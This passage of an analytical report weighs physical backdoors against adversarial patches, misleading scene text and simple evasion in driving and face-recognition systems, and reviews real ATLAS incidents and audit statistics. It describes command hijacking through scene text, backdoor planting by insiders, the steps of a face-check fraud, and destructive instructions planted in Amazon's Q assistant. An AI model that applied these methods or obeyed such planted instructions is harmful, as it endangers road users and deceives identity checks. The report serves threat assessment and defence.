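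The poor results for patches are only a partial argument for planting a backdoor. A backdoor avoids the problem of the unfamiliar model, because the poisoned model is the one in the car. But the system still keeps a detected sign in memory, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign needs a trigger that works at nearly every distance. Backdoor tests with triggers of different sizes suggest that this is difficult.

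### Written text that misleads models

Some newer driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, process language as well as images. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the robustness of such models against physical patches a major concern. An attacker may also be able to fool them much more simply, by writing words where the camera will see them.

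*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes earlier work on misleading text. When researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. Text-sensitive parts of the network pass the text on to the final decision, and both small and large versions of CLIP have this weakness. In tests of 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a later benchmark, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percent.

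The text can blend into the scene. The SceneTAP method uses a language model to choose wording that suits the setting and a position where the text is likely to mislead. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the method also worked in real surroundings.

Text in a scene can affect what a machine does as well as how it describes the scene. *CHAI* (2025) studies "command hijacking", in which words in the scene influence a robot's next action. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot spend too long reasoning. In a car, that delay could be dangerous even if the answer is correct.

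If a few printed words can redirect a driving model, an attacker has little reason to spend months planting a backdoor in it. The attacker can choose the wording freely, without access to the training data and possibly without any computation. But the SCAM average comes from general-purpose models, and a production car may combine the language model with separate sign detection, maps and safety checks. An attacker or defender would need to test the car itself to find out whether the attack works.

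A backdoor can be triggered by graffiti with no obvious meaning, which attracts little attention in a city. This is an advantage over a misleading instruction, which a passer-by can read and may report. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* uses graffiti as a trigger partly because conventional patch-like triggers have clear limitations on real roads.

### Options that need no machine learning

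Many attackers can get what they want without a backdoor, a patch or any knowledge of the model:

- Someone on a watchlist can wear a cap and a face mask.
- An impostor can hold up a printed photograph or play a video of an employee. This needs no accomplice, and weak antispoofing lets some fakes through even without a trigger, as the complete-system tests showed.
- A fraudster who controls the phone or computer used for a remote identity check can replace the camera feed with a prepared video. This method bypasses the camera, so it is much harder to use at a door where the operator owns the equipment.
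- A vandal can put a bag over a stop sign. The car never sees the sign, so its memory has nothing to store, although a detailed map may still show it.

People can notice most of these methods. A bag over a stop sign affects human drivers too, and one of them may call the police. A printed photograph works badly when a guard is next to the camera.

### Who would choose a backdoor

A backdoor makes most sense for someone who already has access, such as an engineer who prepares training data or a supplier who delivers the finished model. Neither has to break in or bribe anyone. Either may also be able to test the trigger before release, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether it will work when first used.

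The number of targets also matters. Planting a backdoor takes the same work whether the model runs in one building or in a million cars, so the work is easier to justify for a state that wants to be able to interfere with a whole fleet than for a burglar interested in one warehouse. But a patch also works on every copy of a model, so having many targets is a reason to choose a backdoor only if it is more reliable or less conspicuous than a patch.

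The strongest reason to choose a backdoor is that the attacker needs an object that looks ordinary. Border guards would notice an agent who wore a printed pattern around the eyes or held a photograph up to the camera, but glasses that thousands of other travellers wear would raise no suspicion. An attacker who wants a car crash to look like an accident also needs an ordinary-looking object.

A backdoor is a poor choice for an outsider with one target or a deadline. The attacker has to poison the data before training, then wait for the developer to release the model and the target to install it. An outsider may not know whether the developer used the poisoned images.

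### A cost example with invented figures

Suppose a gang wants to burgle warehouses that all use the same alarm cameras. The alarm goes off when a person detector finds someone. The gang can wear shirts with a pattern computed to fool the detector, bribe an employee of the camera maker to plant a backdoor triggered by a plain shirt, or cover the lens.

| Method | Preparation | Chance that a break-in succeeds |
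|---|---|---|
| Patterned shirt | $10,000 | 40% |
| Plain shirt and backdoor | $400,000 | 80% |
| Covering the lens | $0 | 67% (two in three) |

The preparation costs include failed attempts, such as bribes that lead nowhere. Each failed break-in costs the gang $20,000. If *F* is the cost of preparation, *p* the chance of success and *L* the cost of a failure, the expected cost of *k* successful break-ins is

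$$C = F + k \cdot \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot L$$

The fraction is the average number of failures for each success. It is 1.5 for the patterned shirt, 0.25 for the backdoor and 0.5 for covering the lens.

| Successful break-ins | Patterned shirt | Backdoor | Covering the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $160,000 | $425,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $610,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 100 | $3,010,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

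The backdoor becomes cheaper than the patterned shirt from the 16th successful break-in, but it takes more than 80 to become cheaper than covering the lens. Leaving lens covering out of the comparison would make the backdoor look much more attractive than it is.

The attacker's choice depends most on the cost of access. If a gang member already works for the camera maker and can plant the backdoor for $20,000, the backdoor is a better choice than the patterned shirt even for a single break-in, and a better choice than covering the lens for five or more.

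The choice also depends on how reliably the patch works. If the patterned shirt worked only 10 percent of the time, the $400,000 backdoor would be cheaper than the shirt from the third break-in onward. At 80 percent, the shirt would always be cheaper.

Model updates can also change which attack is cheaper. Suppose the camera maker installs a newly trained, clean model after every ten successful break-ins, so the gang has to repeat its preparation. Each set of ten then costs $310,000 with the patterned shirt and $450,000 with the backdoor, and the backdoor is never cheaper. If instead the poisoned pictures stay in the training set and every new model learns the backdoor again, the gang pays for the backdoor only once, whereas the shirt would need a new pattern after each update.

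## Checking the record for real cases

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains no case of an attacker using a physical backdoor against a deployed perception system. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, describes 68 cases in the July 2026 release and classifies 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises (tests and demonstrations). None of the 18 incidents involves a backdoor in a vision model, with any kind of trigger.

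The absence of a case from ATLAS does not show that none has occurred, because the catalogue depends on what people report. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has made it easier for outsiders to propose cases. They thank 16 organisations for their help. Most are banks, security firms or technology companies, and none is a carmaker.

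A case that came to light between August and December 2026 would not be in the July release. Others might be in the news, the International AI Safety Report or the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. An assessor who needs a firmer answer should search those too. The few specialists who have commented so far agree with ATLAS. Unnervik, for example, knew of no backdoored weights in real use in 2024.

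### The 18 incidents

| What happened | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fed bad data to a learning system | 2 | Fake ransomware samples on VirusTotal |
| Fraudsters got past a face check, or bought a tool for doing so | 3 | Tax fraud in Shanghai |
| Someone altered images to evade a detector | 1 | Changed logos on phishing websites |
| Someone got into software, model files or servers, or planted malicious code in them | 6 | A fake PyTorch component |
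| Someone misused a language model, or wrote malware that used or targeted one | 6 | Stolen cloud accounts |

Five of the 18 incidents involve models that process images, and MITRE reports no change to the model in any of them. Ten incidents date from 2024 or later, and only one of those, about a tool for fooling identity checks, involves a camera. This may be because attackers, or the people who report cases, have shifted their attention to language models.

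MITRE also rates how much evidence there is for each attack technique, using three ratings defined in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

| Technique | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
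| Manipulate AI Model (general category) | Realized |
| Embed Malware (in a model file) | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (change its weights) | Demonstrated |
| Physical Environment Access | Demonstrated |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Demonstrated |

MITRE rates training data poisoning as "Realized", and its definition includes backdoors. But the two poisoning incidents in the catalogue had no trigger, so the rating isn't evidence that a real attacker has planted a backdoor. MITRE also rates the general category "Manipulate AI Model" as "Realized", probably because of malware hidden in model files, since it rates changes to the weights only as "Demonstrated".

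### Real poisoning of other systems

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. Around 2020, researchers at McAfee noticed an odd rise in reports of one type of ransomware. Someone had used a program called metame to turn a real sample into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants could not run, but several security companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

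The companies were collecting files from VirusTotal themselves, so the uploader did not have to break into any of them. A vision developer that collects user-contributed pictures has the same weakness. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, and the motive is unclear.

The other poisoning incident involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users coordinated to send it racist and abusive messages, partly by using a "repeat after me" function. Tay began using similar language in conversations with other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its launch.

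These cases confirm that outsiders can corrupt the data a deployed system learns from. They are a poor guide to how often someone plants a backdoor, because both were conspicuous. McAfee noticed a flood of near-identical files, and anyone on Twitter could read Tay's replies. The same observers would probably have missed a dormant backdoor.

### Break-ins by people who wanted something else

Several intruders have reached software that vision developers use. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for training and running YOLO object detectors. That put them about as close to perception systems as an outsider could get, and they used the access to mine cryptocurrency on the computers of people who installed the package.

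PyTorch, a software library many developers use to train vision models, had a similar problem two years earlier. From 25 to 30 December 2022, people who installed its pre-release version on Linux could receive a malicious component with the same name as a real one. The component sent the attacker password files, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. MITRE does not report any changes to models or training data.

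Attackers also spent at least seven months exploiting unprotected installations of Ray, a system for running AI work on many computers. The researchers who discovered the attacks valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. Intruders can steal information from these machines or use their computing power. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk on recent malicious attacks, also included attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the model itself.

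The closest anyone is known to have come to a face recognition developer's data was at Clearview AI, whose tool police use to search public photographs for matches. In 2020, a researcher from the security firm spiderSilk found that anyone could register an account on Clearview's private code repository. The repository contained keys to cloud storage with about 70,000 video samples, as well as copies of Clearview's apps. MITRE points out that someone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose. MITRE's catalogue classes the case as an incident, but it reports no tampering, and the person who got in was a researcher.

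Most of these intruders took something they could use or sell immediately, whereas a physical backdoor takes longer to benefit an attacker. However, theft and cryptocurrency mining also leave signs that defenders know how to find, such as unusual network traffic or a busy processor. An intruder who changed some labels and left would have been harder to notice, so the known cases probably understate how often intruders tamper with models.

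Malicious changes can reach a released product even when they are readable. On 13 July 2025, someone added instructions to Amazon's Q coding assistant telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later and acknowledged the problem on 23 July. A coding error stopped the instructions from running. Anyone reading the instructions could tell what they were for, which is not true of altered weights.

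### How criminals have beaten face checks

Attackers have fooled deployed face recognition for large sums of money without touching the training data. In the largest case in ATLAS, two people defrauded a system used by the Shanghai tax office of $77 million, in a scheme that began in 2018. MITRE describes these steps:

1. They bought personal details and high-quality face photographs on an online black market.
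2. They used the details to register accounts in the tax system.
3. They turned the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking.
4. They fed the videos to the face check through a phone with altered software and a virtual camera, so the system never received a picture from a real camera.
5. They sent out invoices through the accounts in the name of a shell company.

In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He used forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. When the identity-checking company ID.me asked for a selfie, he put on the matching wig. Dozens of the claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million. He later went to prison.

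The check failed because it accepted a forged licence. The selfie and the licence showed the same face, so the model was correct to match them. The wig resembles a physical trigger, but it did not make the model behave abnormally.

The remaining face-check incident involves ProKYC, a tool that a criminal group was selling in 2024. It makes fake identity documents and matching videos for opening accounts at financial companies. Its sale suggests that this kind of fraud no longer takes much skill.

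Some people have corrupted the reference photograph instead. In 2018, the German activist group Peng! announced that one of its members had obtained a genuine passport using a photo that blended her face with that of the politician Federica Mogherini. If the blend is good enough, a border system may match either person to the passport. Like the enrolment attacks on door systems, this works on a model without a backdoor.

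ATLAS also includes a real attack on image classifiers outside face recognition. In 2022, researchers at Norton found phishing websites with slightly altered company logos in the records of a commercial detector. In a result rarely seen in real-world cases, the alterations fooled the model that detects copied brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the sites.

### Demonstrations that resemble real cases

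The closest match in ATLAS to a physical backdoor is a 2021 exercise in which researchers examined Android apps from Google's app store. They found 54 that were vulnerable, including apps for face authentication, banknote recognition and parental control. They added a small network to an app's finished model. When this network detected a chosen object in front of the camera, it bypassed the original model and returned an answer of the researchers' choice.

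The attack needed no access to the original training data, only a general image collection and several photographs of the trigger. But the researchers altered their own copies of the apps. A real attacker would have to get an altered copy onto the victim's phone, which MITRE says would require compromising the supply chain. The figure of 54 counts apps that were open to the attack, not apps that anyone attacked.

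In *Machine Learning 102*, published by the security company NCC Group, Schorn (2023) demonstrated a backdoor in a simplified face authentication system similar to one that the American airport security agency was testing in Detroit and Atlanta. The demonstration did not involve the agency's system, so it is not evidence of a backdoor at an airport.

MITRE's security team fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed adversarial patch, which the team computed on a substitute model.

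Researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries (stores of packaged software) that their owners had meant to keep private. About 70 percent let outsiders change the contents, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models. An attacker could have replaced some of those models. This opportunity was common in 2023, but the research does not establish that anyone used it.

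### What 139 practitioners had encountered

Public catalogues miss attacks that companies don't disclose. To learn about these, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. Their later survey, on access to training data, was separate. When asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 24 of the 139 participants (17.3 percent) said yes.

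The participants' descriptions make that figure much less alarming:

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Fooling a finished model with unusual inputs | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Ordinary security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described a partner company's employees who labelled training data. They felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

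The labelling report is a single anonymous account, but it makes sabotage by labellers more than a hypothetical risk to training sets. The labellers had access to the data, and fear of losing their jobs gave them a motive even if no outsider paid them. Sabotage of this kind is still far from a backdoor. Scattered wrong labels make a model worse in general, which ordinary testing can reveal. To plant a backdoor, the labellers would have had to choose an object and consistently mislabel the pictures that contained it.

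Two of the three reports of fooled models described image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. The participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. They were probably right, since driving models make many mistakes without being attacked, but a successful physical backdoor attack would be described the same way.

An accidental fault can also be mistaken for an attack. Another participant saw what looked like poisoning when one very common family of malware distorted a model, but the cause turned out to be a badly configured filter. An unexplained failure is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the lack of an obvious attacker does little to rule one out.

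Two poisoning reports from 139 people is 1.4 percent. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 0.2 and 5 percent. The sample was also not random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers, much as they did for their later survey. Only about eight participants worked for computer vision organisations, and fewer than a third of participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning. The researchers also asked how relevant participants considered backdoors, but left the participants' reasons out of the published analysis because the topic was so close to poisoning.

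### How an attack could stay out of the record

For a backdoor attack to become a public case, someone has to notice the failure, suspect more than an ordinary error, find the backdoor and publish the finding. People probably mistake most of these failures for ordinary errors. If a door opens for the wrong person, the operator may blame the matching threshold and make it stricter. Even an operator who suspects a backdoor often cannot inspect the model's weights or training data, because the vendor has them.

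A vendor that found a backdoor might not disclose it either, because it would have to tell customers that its product had been recognising the wrong people. The survey by Grosse and colleagues was anonymous, but one person still refused to take part for reasons of confidentiality, and some who reported a circumvention gave no details.

How much these losses matter depends on the attack. The percentages below are invented to compare a quiet entry through an office door with a fatal car crash. Each is the chance of passing that step after passing the earlier ones.

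| Step | Office door | Fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | 20% | 100% |
| Investigators examine the model and its training data | 20% | 60% |
| They find the backdoor | 50% | 50% |
| The finding becomes public | 50% | 100% |
| **Chance of a public case** | **1%** | **30%** |

If the attacks are independent, there would be about a 60 percent chance that none of 50 quiet door entries became public. A 95 percent chance of at least one public case would take about 300 door entries, or nine fatal crashes.

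So the lack of known cases is decent evidence against frequent, dramatic attacks on cars, but poor evidence against occasional entries by a spy or an employee. The calculation also understates the attacker's risk in using one backdoor repeatedly, because investigators could notice the same object in several failures.

### What a clean audit would prove

Audits provide better evidence than a lack of news, because the auditors have at least looked. Suppose that a share *p* of all deployed models have backdoors, and that auditors examine *n* models chosen at random with a method that never misses one. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that still leaves a 5 percent chance of finding nothing is

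$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

No real audit catches everything. If the method finds a backdoor with probability *s*, the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \cdot s}$$

The table gives the highest share of backdoored models that would be consistent with a clean result:

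| Models audited | Finds every backdoor | Finds half | Finds one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No useful limit |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

An audit has to count different models rather than installations, so a thousand doors that run the same vendor's model count as one. The sample may also be biased, because vendors that volunteer for an audit may be more careful than those that refuse.

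None of the 139 survey participants described a backdoor, but there is no indication that they had audited their models for backdoors, so it would be a mistake to use 139 as *n* and put the limit at about 2 percent (3/139). Düzgün's scan of model repositories has the same problem, because it looked only for malicious files.

Carlini and colleagues did search for poisoned web domains, but they covered only two datasets and one method of attack. With *n* = 2, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78 percent of datasets affected. Two clean datasets are therefore almost no evidence about the others, though nobody believes the true figure is near 78 percent.

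ATLAS cannot supply *n* either. It has categories for incidents and exercises, but none for an audit that found nothing.

### Government tests with planted backdoors

In 2019, IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors. The organisers trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some and challenged research teams to identify those models. Early rounds used image classifiers trained on artificial traffic signs.

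A test like this measures *s*, the chance that a method finds a backdoor. It doesn't increase *n*, because the models came from the organisers, not from cameras or cars in use. A good score also applies only to triggers and models similar to those tested. A method that finds backdoors triggered by coloured shapes on artificial signs may miss one triggered by sunglasses in a commercial face recognition model.

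SABER, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is closer to real use because it is meant to build a team that attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. But a successful attack would show that a system is vulnerable, not that an enemy has already planted a backdoor in it. To add to *n*, the team would also have to examine each system for existing backdoors and publish how many it had checked.

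A buyer can ask a vendor for the same information on a smaller scale. "We found no backdoors" means little unless the vendor also says which models it examined, whether the auditors had the weights and training data, and how many test backdoors the same method found when the triggers were real objects.
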